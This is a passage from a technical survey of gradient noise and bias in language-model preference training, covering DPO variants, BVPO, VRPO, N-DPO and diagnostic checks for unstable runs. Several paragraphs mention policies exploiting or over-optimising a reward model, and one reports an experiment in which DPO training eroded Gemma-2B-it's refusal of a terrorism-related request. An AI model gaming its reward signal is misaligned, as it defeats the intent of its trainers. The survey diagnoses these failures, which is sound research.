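| Fixed baseline, full importance weights | no | yes | yes |
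| Fixed baseline, clipped weights | no | no | generally no |
| Group mean of rewards, no KL penalty, no weights or clipped ones | yes | yes | generally no |
| Group mean of KL-regularised returns, GVPO, REBEL's pairwise loss | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, with the baseline lowered by δ | yes | yes | moves towards the data |
| DPO | yes | yes | yes, if labels follow the Bradley-Terry model |

A trainer can check an implementation by adding 10 to every reward in a stored batch and recomputing the gradient without updating the model. The average change in the gradient over many batches measures how strongly the reward level moves the policy towards or away from the data. A method passes the check if the reward level has no effect on average, but it can still converge to the wrong answer, as the fourth row shows.

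## Reducing the noise that remains in DPO gradients

DPO passes the shift test, but its gradients are still noisy. In the two-answer example, the label favours A with probability σ(1), or about 0.73. At the start of training, a label for A moves A's logit in proportion to +0.5β, and a label for B moves it in proportion to −0.5β. The mean is 0.23β and the standard deviation is 0.44β, so the noise in a single label is almost twice the signal. Changing β scales the mean and standard deviation equally, so their ratio stays the same.

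The noise scale, which is the variance divided by the squared mean, is 3.7 here. That is tiny next to the 441 of REINFORCE without a baseline, but it grows during training. Let q be the probability that the judge favours A, and p = σ(βΔ) the model's implicit probability. The step is β(1 − p) with probability q and −βp otherwise, which gives

mean = β(q − p), variance = β²q(1 − q).

The variance doesn't depend on p, so it stays the same while the signal shrinks. When p reaches 0.70, the noise scale is about 200.

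### Prompts, pairs and labels

The variance of a DPO gradient is the sum of four parts, which come from the choice of prompt, the choice of responses to that prompt, the label on the pair and the estimate of the log-probabilities. An ordinary language model computes log-probabilities exactly, so the last part is zero.

If the trainer samples both answers from the starting policy, half of the pairs contain two identical answers and give no gradient. The total variance is then 0.112β², of which the labels contribute 0.098β² and the choice of pair contributes 0.013β². The noise scale is 8.4, compared with 1 for the leave-one-out policy gradient, which uses the exact reward gap on the same pairs.

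Larger batches reduce all of these parts, but they can't remove errors in the dataset itself. With 100 labels comparing A and B, the fitted log-odds have a standard error of 0.23. At β = 0.5, the trained policy would typically end with π(A) between 0.82 and 0.92, where the correct value is 0.88. More passes through the same labels can't narrow that range.

Collecting k labels for each pair divides the label variance by k, but leaves less money for new pairs. Let L be the variance from a single label, V the variance from prompts and pairs, and c the cost of producing a new pair, measured in labels. For a fixed budget, the error is proportional to

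(c + k)(V + L/k),

which is smallest at k = √(cL/V). In the example with c = 1, this is 2.7 labels per pair. Real datasets contain many prompts, which raises V and favours fewer labels on each pair. If new pairs cost nothing, one label per pair is best.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for emotion labels. On one corpus, the first additional label on an item reduced the error in predicting annotators' votes by 0.583 nats, and the second by only 0.221. Spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 budget settings, significantly so in 14.

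When a reward model supplies the labels, the trainer can remove all label noise by using soft labels. A soft label of 0.73 produces a step of 0.23β every time. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) also uses soft labels to weight pairs. Its gradient is nearly as large as DPO's when the label is 0.95 but much smaller when it is 0.55.

The choice of pairs matters more when there are many possible responses, because a stored dataset may contain few of the responses that the improved policy would give. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) compares DPO on a fixed dataset with DPO on new pairs sampled from the current policy in each round. To reach an error of ε, the size of the fixed dataset must grow in proportion to 1/ε², while the number of on-policy rounds must grow only in proportion to ln(1/ε). In experiments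 with a reward model as the judge, *PILAF* (2025) found that a better rule for sampling pairs stabilised DPO and gave higher rewards at a lower KL divergence.

These gains come from more informative pairs, which on-policy sampling doesn't always provide. In the two-answer example, a policy with π(A) = 0.99 produces two different answers in only 2% of pairs. Selecting prompts by preference variance is one way to avoid labelling near-identical responses.

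### Mistaken labels

Even without annotation errors, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 27% of labels will favour B. If annotation errors also flip 10% of all labels at random, the share favouring A falls to 68%, the noise scale at the start of training rises from 3.7 to 6.3, and DPO fits a reward gap of 0.78 instead of the true gap of 1. A larger dataset would reduce the noise but wouldn't correct the bias in the fitted gap.

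Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced in 2024, corrects the bias when the flip rate ε is known. Its loss combines the DPO loss for the recorded label with the loss for the opposite label:

[(1 − ε) L(y_w, y_l) − ε L(y_l, y_w)] / (1 − 2ε).

The method removes bias, so its expected gradient is the one that clean labels would give. But dividing by 1 − 2ε enlarges every step, and in the example this raises the variance from 0.216β² to 0.337β².

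Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, try to identify the faulty labels instead. They use the model's own log-ratio margin to judge whether each pair is correctly labelled, flipped or a tie, and change the training signal accordingly. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO averaged 60.5%, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

The model may classify genuine disagreement as error. If it treated every label for B as flipped, all the labels would favour A and the policy's preference for A would drift towards certainty. Cho and colleagues tested for this self-confirmation and found that the classification remained stable.

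### A control variate for pairs

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, reduce the noise in preference data with a control variate, the general technique of which a baseline is one example. They first train an auxiliary model to predict which response people will prefer. The loss for the main model then has three terms:

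loss on the recorded label − predicted loss on the same pair + predicted loss on new pairs from the reference policy.

The last two terms cancel on average if the stored pairs also came from the reference policy. The prediction depends on the pair but not on its label, so the subtraction can remove only the variance that comes from the choice of pair. In the example, that variance is 0.013β² out of 0.112β².

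Ye and colleagues prove that the method reduces the variance of the trained parameters when the reward model is misspecified, meaning it can't represent people's true preferences. When the reward model is correctly specified, the method offers no gain in large samples, because the expected DPO gradient at the optimum is zero for every pair and there is no variation between pairs to remove.

On Anthropic's dialogue dataset, a GPT judge preferred the method's responses over DPO's 78–81% of the time. Lower variance may not fully explain this. The experiments used one new pair per prompt to estimate the third term, and in the two-answer example a single pair adds back as much variance as the second term removes. The auxiliary model also labels responses that no human has judged, which amounts to extra training data. On Reddit summaries, where the reference policy differed from the one that had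 produced the data, the gains were smaller.

### One sampled trace in a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes a trace of intermediate steps before it answers. If judges compare only the answers, DPO should use the probability of each answer summed over all the traces r that could lead to it:

π(y|x) = Σ_r π(r|x) π(y|x,r).

There are far too many traces to compute this sum. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) avoids it by learning a reward for answers and training with reinforcement learning, where a policy gradient can multiply the answer's reward by the score of the whole sampled text, including the trace. DPO needs the answer's log-probability inside the logistic function, so trainers usually substitute the joint probability of the answer and the one trace the model wrote.

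The joint log-probability equals log π(y|x) + log π(r|x,y). The second term is the log-probability of the trace given the answer. Its gradient averages to zero over the current policy's traces, so at the first step it adds noise but no bias. Bias appears later, as the stored traces become outdated and the second term's randomness starts to affect the weight of each pair.

The noise can be large. Suppose that before answering A or B, the model makes 100 independent choices of wording, each between two equally likely options that don't affect the answer. If each choice has its own parameter, each one adds 0.125β² to the gradient variance at the start of training. Together they add 12.5β², which is 64 times the variance from the label.

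Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, introduce Bias-Variance Optimized Preference Optimization (BVPO) to reduce this noise. For each prompt, BVPO also generates answers with the trace left empty, ranks them and computes a second DPO gradient from the resulting pair. It then mixes the trace gradient g_t with the empty-trace gradient g_e:

g_c = α g_t + (1 − α) g_e, with α between 0 and 1.

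For fixed prompts, answers and labels, g_e doesn't vary with the sampled traces. The variance from trace sampling is therefore

Var(g_c) = α² Var(g_t).

At α = 0.5, the trace noise in the example falls from 12.5β² to 3.1β². The theorem covers only noise from trace sampling, not noise from labels or prompts. Multiplying g_t by α would also scale the trace noise by α², but it would shrink the signal too, so BVPO helps only if g_e replaces the lost signal.

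The price is bias. The empty-trace gradient improves answers given without reasoning, and this may not be the direction that improves answers given after reasoning. Zhu, Chen and colleagues derive the α that minimises the mean squared distance from the ideal gradient, the one based on the full sum over traces:

α* = [tr(Σ_e − Σ_te) + ‖b_e‖² − b_t·b_e] / E‖g_t − g_e‖².

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the nearest endpoint is best. b_t and b_e are the biases of the two gradients, Σ_e is the covariance matrix of g_e, Σ_te is the covariance between g_t and g_e, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

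Suppose g_t is unbiased with variance v, and g_e has no variance but a bias of length b. The formula for the best α then reduces to b²/(v + b²). If v is 3b², this α is 0.25 and the mean squared error is 0.75b², compared with 3b² for g_t alone and b² for g_e alone.

Averaging over 30 pairs would divide v by 30 but leave the bias unchanged, so the best α would rise to 0.91. A low learning rate has a similar effect, because it averages out noise but not bias. BVPO should therefore help most with small batches and large steps. Trainers can't compute the ideal gradient in practice, so they have to tune α by experiment.

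Zhu, Chen and colleagues tested BVPO on three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using UltraFeedback prompts and a reward model that scored only the final answers. The table shows win rates in percent. The second column compares how much log-probabilities varied between responses with and without reasoning.

| Model | Variance ratio of log-probabilities | AlpacaEval 2, with reasoning: DPO | BVPO | Arena-Hard, without reasoning: DPO | BVPO |
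|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion | 10.2 | 18.3 | 26.1 | 17.7 | 24.5 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 3.7 | 6.4 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 1.2 | 48.9 | 50.6 | 61.6 | 66.8 |

BVPO's gains over the best rival method were largest for the 7-billion-parameter model, at 7.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.8 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. BVPO also raised average scores on six mathematics benchmarks by 0.9 to 1.3 points over DPO, although the training data were general conversation.

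With reasoning on, the gain on AlpacaEval 2 was largest for the model whose log-probabilities varied most, as the variance explanation predicts. But this comparison covers only three models, and the ratio is indirect evidence because DPO uses log-probabilities relative to the reference policy, which cancels much of their variation.

BVPO also uses an additional pair for each prompt and trains the model to answer without a trace. This could explain part of its advantage, especially in the tests without reasoning. On the 8-billion-parameter model, DPO lowered the Arena-Hard score without reasoning from 65.2% to 61.6%, while BVPO raised it to 66.8%. Giving DPO two pairs with traces for every prompt would be a fairer test of whether reduced variance explains the advantage.

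*Reasoning Matters* (2026) later also separated reasoning from answers. It adds a second preference objective for models that reason about images, to give the reasoning a more precise training signal, not to reduce variance.

### A sampled likelihood in diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model starts with fully masked text and fills in many tokens in parallel. Computing the exact log-probability of a response is impractical, so trainers use the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which measures how well the model restores a response after random masking. For each sample, they draw a timestep, which sets the share of tokens to mask, and then draw which tokens to mask. Unlike with reasoning traces, they can easily draw many samples for the same response.

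Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, put these estimates into the DPO loss. With B̂ for an estimated ELBO, the quantity inside the logistic function becomes

ŝ = β[(B̂_π(y_w) − B̂_ref(y_w)) − (B̂_π(y_l) − B̂_ref(y_l))].

The estimate ŝ averages to the value s that exact ELBOs would give, but the loss −log σ(ŝ) doesn't average to −log σ(s), because −log σ is curved. For example, if s = 0 and the noise adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability, the exact loss is 0.69 and the average noisy loss is 1.13.

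The weights in the gradient become biased too. At s = 2, the average weight is 0.26 when it should be 0.12, and at s = −2 it is 0.74 when it should be 0.88. So pairs that the model already orders correctly get too much weight, and pairs it orders wrongly get too little. If the noise stayed this large throughout training, the fitted reward gap between A and B would be about 1.9 instead of 1.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues prove that the bias in the loss is at most the average standard deviation of ŝ, and that the added variance for each pair is at most four times the average variance of ŝ. A larger batch averages out the variance but not the bias, so reducing the bias requires a better estimate for each pair.

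Their method, Variance-Reduced Preference Optimization (VRPO), does this in three ways. (Ye and colleagues gave their control-variate method the same name.)

- **Budget.** VRPO averages n samples for each ELBO, which divides its variance by n. The default is eight.
- **Allocation.** It draws a new timestep for every sample. With n_t timesteps and n_m maskings at each, the variance is V_t/n_t + V_m/(n_t n_m), where V_t comes from the timesteps and V_m from the maskings. For a fixed total n_t n_m, this is smallest when n_m = 1.
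- **Shared noise.** It uses the same timesteps and maskings for the policy and the reference policy. Their errors are then similar and largely cancel in the difference.

*Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2025) found that most of an ELBO's variance comes from the random timestep, which explains why allocation matters. The paper replaces the random timesteps with fixed ones. According to *DACA-GRPO* (2026), this reduces the variance but does not remove the bias in the estimate at each timestep.

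To test VRPO, Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA on 350,000 preference pairs and varied one technique at a time.

| Timesteps × maskings | Shared noise | Variance of ŝ | Gradient variance from sampling | GSM8K (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 13.5 |
| 1 × 4 | yes | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 13.8 |
| 2 × 2 | yes | 4.7 | 2.5 | 82.3 | 13.4 |
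| 4 × 1 | yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1 | yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 14.3 |
| 4 × 1 | no | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 15.6 |

Before preference training, LLaDA scored 78.6% on GSM8K and 10.0% on Arena-Hard. Most of the gain on GSM8K came from using more than one sample, while most of the gain on Arena-Hard came with a single sample. Eight samples take about eight times the computation of one, and the comparison doesn't show whether using the extra computation on more preference pairs would have worked as well. With four samples, allocating them better raised the GSM8K score from 81.4% to 82.8% without extra computation.

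Turning off shared noise made the variance of ŝ about a thousand times larger, but the gradient variance only about four times larger. The weight in a DPO gradient always lies between 0 and β, which limits the effect of a bad estimate. The loss has no such limit, and its sampling variance rose from 0.003 to 62. The GSM8K score fell by less than a point, and the Arena-Hard score was the highest in the comparison. Zhu, Wang and colleagues suggest that separate maskings might expose the model to more varied data.

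Other developers have adopted these methods. *DIFFA-2* (2026) applies VRPO, with four samples and shared maskings, to a diffusion model for audio. *LLaDA2.0* (2025), which scales diffusion language models to 100 billion parameters, applies DPO with ELBO estimates to 1.5 million pairs.

*AR-MAP* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) avoids the noisy estimates by using the fact that some diffusion models started out as ordinary language models. It trains the ordinary version with DPO, then adds the resulting change in weights, multiplied by a scale factor, to the diffusion model. On an 8-billion-parameter model, this averaged 72.2% over six benchmarks, against 70.3% for VRPO and 66.7% for DPO with plain ELBO estimates. But the 72.2% relies on a scale factor chosen separately for each benchmark. The best single factor tested on all six averaged 69.2%, slightly below VRPO.

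### How these remedies compare with a baseline

A baseline and the methods above all control the error of an estimate, but they act at different points in the calculation:

| Method | Where it acts | Noise it reduces | Effect on the expected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline in a policy gradient | the reward, before it multiplies the score | random scores multiplied by the reward level | none on fresh samples |
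| Control variate of Ye and colleagues | the loss on each pair | choice of pairs | none if the pairs come from the reference policy |
| BVPO | the finished gradient | trace sampling | moves it towards the empty-trace gradient |
| VRPO of Zhu, Wang and colleagues | the log-probability estimates | random timesteps and maskings | brings it closer to the gradient with exact ELBOs |

Shared noise resembles a baseline most closely in form, because both subtract something correlated with the error. But a baseline couldn't replace it, because a constant added to the implicit rewards of both responses cancels in the DPO loss and leaves the errors in the four ELBO estimates unchanged.

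Policy gradients for diffusion models need these remedies as well as a baseline. *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that noisy ELBO estimates also destabilise this training, and tries to reduce the noise by changing how the model generates responses. The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) describes several other remedies, including clipping and calibrating the estimates against the rewards.

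Preference training can also use a baseline when the data are unpaired. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) trains on single responses marked as good or bad. There is no second response to cancel the overall level of the estimated log-ratios, so the method subtracts their batch average. The paper proves that no other constant shared across the batch gives the centred estimates a lower sampling variance. But this baseline is inside a logistic function, so changing it also changes the expected gradient, even on fresh samples.

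## Recognising what is destabilising a run

The noise figures for answers A and B come from exact formulas. For a language model, the trainer has to estimate the noise from sampled gradients, and one procedure works for PPO, GRPO, DPO or any other loss. Freeze a checkpoint and compute the gradients g₁ to g_m of m independent minibatches without updating the model. With ḡ for their average, the noise is the sample variance

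V = Σ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² / (m − 1).

The squared norm of ḡ overestimates the squared signal, because averaging m minibatches still leaves noise with a variance of V/m. The corrected estimate is

squared signal = ‖ḡ‖² − V/m,

and the noise-to-signal ratio is V divided by this number. For example, if 16 minibatches give ‖ḡ‖² = 2 and V = 16, the squared signal is 2 − 16/16 = 1 and the ratio is 16. This is the method of *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, with one minibatch as the small batch and all 16 together as the large one. The trainer only has to keep a running sum of the gradients and of their squared norms. Multiplying the ratio by the number of responses in a minibatch gives the noise scale per response.

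The estimate of the squared signal can be noisy. If the noise is normally distributed and spreads evenly over 100 directions, the estimate in this example has a standard error of 0.25. If all the noise lies along the signal's direction, the standard error is 2.5 and the estimate is useless. A negative estimate means that the measurement needs more minibatches.

### Why the ratio and not the gradient norm

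Most training logs already include the gradient norm, but it mixes signal and noise. In the example, a single minibatch has an expected squared norm of 1 + 16 = 17, of which 16 is noise. The norm also depends on the reward scale in a policy gradient and on β at the start of DPO training. Changing either one multiplies V and the squared signal by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025) therefore compared ratios rather than raw variances in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with five estimators and averaged the ratio over each run. The averages were 17,400 for PPO, 16,700 for leave-one-out, 16,300 for ReMax, 14,300 for GRPO and 13,400 for a leave-one-out baseline weighted by squared score norms. Accuracy on the GSM8K benchmark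 rose in nearly the same order, from 81.1% for PPO to 85.9% for the weighted baseline. On OlympiadBench, however, GRPO had the lowest accuracy of the five despite having the second-lowest ratio.

A low ratio doesn't guarantee a good gradient, because the ratio measures noise and not bias. An update that always points in the same wrong direction has a ratio of zero.

A high ratio isn't necessarily a fault either, because it rises as the policy approaches an optimum and also depends on the learning rate. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* reports that cutting the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16 raised the noise scale 16-fold, and restoring the old settings brought it back down. This happens because smaller steps let the parameters settle closer to a minimum, where the true gradient is small. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, found the same sensitivity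 across 433 training runs, none of them preference training. For one language model, changing only the learning rate moved the noise scale by almost a factor of ten, although well-tuned runs with different batch sizes had similar curves. When comparing two objectives, it is therefore best to measure both at the same checkpoint, with the same number of responses per minibatch, and before clipping the gradient norm.

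### Symptoms and first checks

The measurement is too expensive to run at every step, so trainers rely on cheaper signals to decide when to look closer.

| Method | Symptom | Likely causes | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Critic's explained variance near or below zero | Critic is still untrained, or started from unsuitable weights | Compare its predictions with the average reward of several continuations from the same point |
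| Policy gradient | Many groups with identical rewards | Prompts too easy or too hard, or a fault in the scoring code | Count all-correct and all-wrong groups separately, and read some responses |
| Policy gradient | Jumps in divergence from the reference policy | Learning rate too high, KL penalty too weak, reward model exploited | Plot the divergence beside the reward and an independent quality score |
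| Policy gradient | Gradient norm keeps growing | More noise, outdated responses, or a stronger signal early in training | Measure V and the squared signal separately |
| DPO | Margins far above zero on nearly all training pairs | Too many passes through the data, or a large β | Compare margins on training pairs and held-out pairs |
| DPO | Log-probabilities of both responses fall | Noisy labels, similar responses in a pair, interference between pairs | Check pairs with reliable labels, then sample new responses and judge them |

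Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives a similar guide to diagnosing runs with checkable rewards. If the reward stays at zero, for example, he recommends checking the variance within groups, the code that extracts answers and the reward for correct formatting. A broken answer extractor produces the same log as a task that is too hard.

### Policy-gradient runs

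The usual summary statistic for a critic is its explained variance, 1 − Var(R − V̂)/Var(R), where R is the final reward and V̂ the critic's prediction. A negative value means that subtracting the predictions leaves more variance than subtracting a constant would. *EVPO* (2026) reports that the sign of the explained variance reliably predicts whether the critic helps or hurts.

High explained variance can mislead in two ways. Suppose again that half of the prompts have answers worth 11 and 10 and the other half have answers worth −3 and −4. A critic that predicts only each prompt's average reward explains 99.5% of the variance, even though its predictions don't vary with the response. If all its predictions are 7 too low, the explained variance doesn't change, but the gradient variance at p = 0.5 rises from 0 to 12.25. Trainers should therefore also log the critic's average error, and compute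 explained variance after subtracting each prompt's mean reward.

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) documents the first problem in real runs. The researchers estimated the true value of intermediate states by sampling several continuations from each. These estimates changed sharply within a response, while the critic's predictions stayed comparatively flat. Because neighbouring tokens give the critic nearly the same gradient, the researchers trained it on only three well-separated states per response, which reduced the flattening and improved the policy. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) describes a more abrupt failure on problems that need long reasoning, where validation scores and response length fell as soon as training started. The paper attributes this to biased value estimates.

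Groups with identical rewards are easier to recognise. *SPEED-RL* (2025) points out that dropping prompts the policy always or never solves does not change the gradient. Nearly identical rewards are harder to spot under GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation hides how small the differences are.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show that divergence can become unstable even with a sound baseline. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a leave-one-out baseline throughout. Some runs had a KL penalty and others an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over more varied text. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the runs with the KL penalty remained stable, but all three model sizes over-optimised the reward with the entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did so even at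 a twentieth of that rate, and never beat the starting model. In runs with the smallest model, the entropy bonus rose when the policy was exploiting the reward model and fell when training was stable. Each setting had only one random seed, so the differences between model sizes may be due to chance.

A growing gradient norm can be harmless. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the norm rose smoothly early in a successful DAPO run and then settled. In the Optimal Token Baseline runs that collapsed, by contrast, it surged suddenly after hundreds of steps of improvement.

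Old data can destabilise a run without changing the variance of the advantages. In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) trained code models on 8,321 stored programs with leave-one-out baselines. The smallest Qwen model peaked after four passes through the data and solved nothing by the seventh. The variance of the advantages stayed flat in every run, but the variance of the tokens' log-probabilities reached 3,224 and 4,095 in two runs that collapsed. At learning rates of 10⁻⁶ or below, the log-probability variance ended under 0.12.

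Anand and colleagues conclude that variance in the model's outputs, rather than in the advantages, destabilises offline training. The flat advantages are weak evidence for this, since stored rewards don't change and the code also rescaled the advantages in each group. Still, the collapses show that flat advantages don't guarantee stable training. Log-probability variance is also hard to use as a warning sign, because it rose in the most successful runs before they collapsed. Anand and colleagues therefore recommend using it alongside a measure of how far the stored tokens lie from the model's own choices to decide when to stop training.

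### DPO runs with saturated margins

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) logs a run that shows both DPO symptoms. It trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue dataset for 1,000 passes, far more than is usual. The table gives average log-probabilities:

| Pass | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
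| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The gap grew by 117. At β = 0.1, a pair with that margin would have a gradient weight of about 0.00001, so it would contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Kruzhilov's formula implies that a larger β causes saturation at smaller margins.

Saturation reduces the effective batch size. If each pair has weight w = σ(−βΔ), the effective number of pairs is (Σw)²/Σw². For a batch of 64 with 60 weights of 0.001 and four of 0.5, this is 4.2. The pairs that keep their weight are those the model still orders wrongly, which are more likely than the rest to be mislabelled. With AdamW, which rescales small gradients, a few such pairs can largely determine the updates.

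### Likelihood displacement

The average log-probability of the preferred responses in that run fell by 61 while the loss improved, which researchers call likelihood displacement. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If the preferred response's log-ratio changes by −4 and the rejected one's by −6, the margin grows by 2, the same as if they had changed by +1 and −1.

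If A and B are the only possible answers, they can't both become less likely, because their probabilities sum to one. Suppose there is a third answer, C, that never appears in the preference data. The reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and β is 1. A policy with probabilities of 0.585, 0.215 and 0.2 then has the same DPO loss as one with 0.2, 0.074 and 0.726. Under the second policy, A is half as likely as it was under the reference policy, and C is the most likely answer.

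Shared parameters explain how training can get there. Let s_w and s_l be the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. A small gradient step on one pair changes their log-probabilities in proportion to

‖s_w‖² − s_w·s_l for the preferred response, and s_w·s_l − ‖s_l‖² for the rejected one.

The margin always grows, in proportion to ‖s_w − s_l‖², but the preferred response becomes less likely if s_w·s_l exceeds ‖s_w‖². This requires the two scores to point in similar directions and the rejected response's score to be longer. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) summarises earlier findings consistent with this, which link displacement to pairs whose responses the model treats as similar.

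Other pairs can interfere too. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that the gradient from one pair also changes the likelihood of related responses in others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes another mechanism, the squeezing effect. Suppose the next token has three candidates with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a gradient step on the output logits pushes the last one down. The log-probabilities then change in proportion to +0.26, −0.24 and −1.34, so the most likely token gains and the middle one loses, even though the step did not target it.

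Displacement can undo safety training. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* describes an experiment by Razin and colleagues in which Gemma-2B-it initially refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. DPO training shifted probability away from refusals, and the model could then comply.

A falling average log-ratio for preferred responses doesn't prove displacement, though. At β = 0.1 in the two-answer example, the optimal policy gives A a log-ratio of 0.7 and B one of −9.3. Since 27% of labels favour B, the average log-ratio of preferred responses is −2.0, even though there is no third answer to gain probability. It is therefore best to check the log-ratio on pairs with reliable labels. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) had such pairs, because its benchmark marks individual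 actions as correct or wrong. Across 16 DPO configurations, the sign of the preferred response's log-ratio was a better indicator of a checkpoint's quality than the margin or the share of correctly ordered pairs.

### A penalty on the pair's total probability

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, try to prevent displacement with N-DPO, which adds a penalty to the loss:

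λ ( log [ (π̄(y_w|x) + π̄(y_l|x)) / (π̄_ref(y_w|x) + π̄_ref(y_l|x)) ] )².

Here π̄ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The penalty is zero when the pair's total is the same as under the reference policy. N-DPO also uses length-normalised log-probabilities in the DPO loss itself.

Their token-level analysis suggests that displacement is concentrated in a few tokens. After DPO training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each response was typically around −10. These outliers can therefore account for much of the fall in a response's likelihood, which helps explain how a model can improve while its preferred responses become less likely. The penalty's gradient is largest for unlikely tokens, so it acts mainly on these outliers.

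The table shows the results for this model, in percent for the win rates and in percentage points for the benchmarks:

| | Starting model | DPO | N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected win rate | 18.84 | 21.72 | 24.97 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 25.09 | 24.18 | 27.57 |
| Average change on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks | – | −3.25 | +3.04 |

The length-corrected win rate is 15% higher than DPO's in relative terms, whereas the paper's abstract reports 20%. Much of the gain probably comes from length normalisation. In a separate comparison, length-normalised DPO scored 28.5% without the penalty and 29.4% with it. The penalty added 1.9 points for a Mistral model and 0.7 for an OLMo model. Its effect on outlier tokens also varied. On Mistral, these tokens had an average log-ratio of −4.1 with DPO and −6.0 with N-DPO.

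Im and colleagues attribute displacement to a lack of normalisation. In their illustration, the likelihoods of two trained responses fall while that of an unseen third stays the same, so the total drops below one and renormalising raises the third response's probability. But a language model's softmax output always sums to one, as the paper notes, so no separate normalisation step can go wrong. Any probability the two trained responses lose goes directly to unseen responses.

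When the data contain no information about other responses, the penalty keeps the pair's total probability where it was. This is a cautious default, but it is sometimes wrong. If another response, C, is much worse than both A and B, the optimal policy gives A and B more probability in total, and the penalty hinders that increase.

For long responses, the penalty doesn't conserve actual probability either. A log-probability of −247 corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁷, so losing all of it would free almost nothing for other responses. The danger is that many similar responses depend on the same parameters and may become less likely too. Length-normalised probabilities can detect this, but they don't sum to one over all responses.

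The N-DPO penalty constrains the policy's own probabilities and moves the optimum, whereas centring rewards in policy-gradient training is a different kind of normalisation that leaves the optimum unchanged when the samples are fresh.

### When the reference policy ranks a pair wrongly

A policy can also improve on every pair and still rank the rejected response first. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, study this case. Write δ for log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), and δ_ref for the same gap under the reference policy. The KL-regularised optimum has

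δ* = δ_ref + (r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))/β.

The optimal policy under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) ranks the preferred response y_w above the rejected response y_l only if δ_ref > −(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))/β, where δ_ref is the reference model's log-probability of y_w minus that of y_l. According to one theorem, DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this condition holds for every pair.

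The condition determines which response ranks higher, but not whether the two optima coincide. Suppose the reference policy gives A a probability of only 0.05, so δ_ref is −2.94, and β is 0.5. The reward gap of 1 raises δ by 2, to −0.94, and the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.28. DPO with Bradley-Terry labels has its minimum at the same point, where β(δ − δ_ref) = 1. Both methods still rank B above A because the KL penalty outweighs the evidence for A.

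Yang and colleagues also argue that vanishing gradients can leave DPO stuck at a policy that improves on the reference but still prefers the rejected response. This effect seems mild. Every pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.5, however wrong the reference policy is. By the time A and B are equally likely in the example, the weight has fallen to 0.19, or to 0.43 with β = 0.1. If all the labels favour A, training will eventually make A more likely than B.

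DPO's usual accuracy measure compares implicit rewards, so it can reach 100% while the policy still generates B more often. A trainer can also log the sign of δ, but when the responses differ in length, a negative δ may only mean that the preferred response is longer.

Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds γ times the average δ to the KL-regularised objective. In the DPO loss, this becomes a margin of γ(1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)). Responses as unlikely as those in the GPT-2 run would require an extremely small γ or some form of length normalisation.

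A second version, E-CPOC, requires δ to reach a minimum γ and uses the margin

(β/τ) log(1 + exp(τ(γ − δ_ref))),

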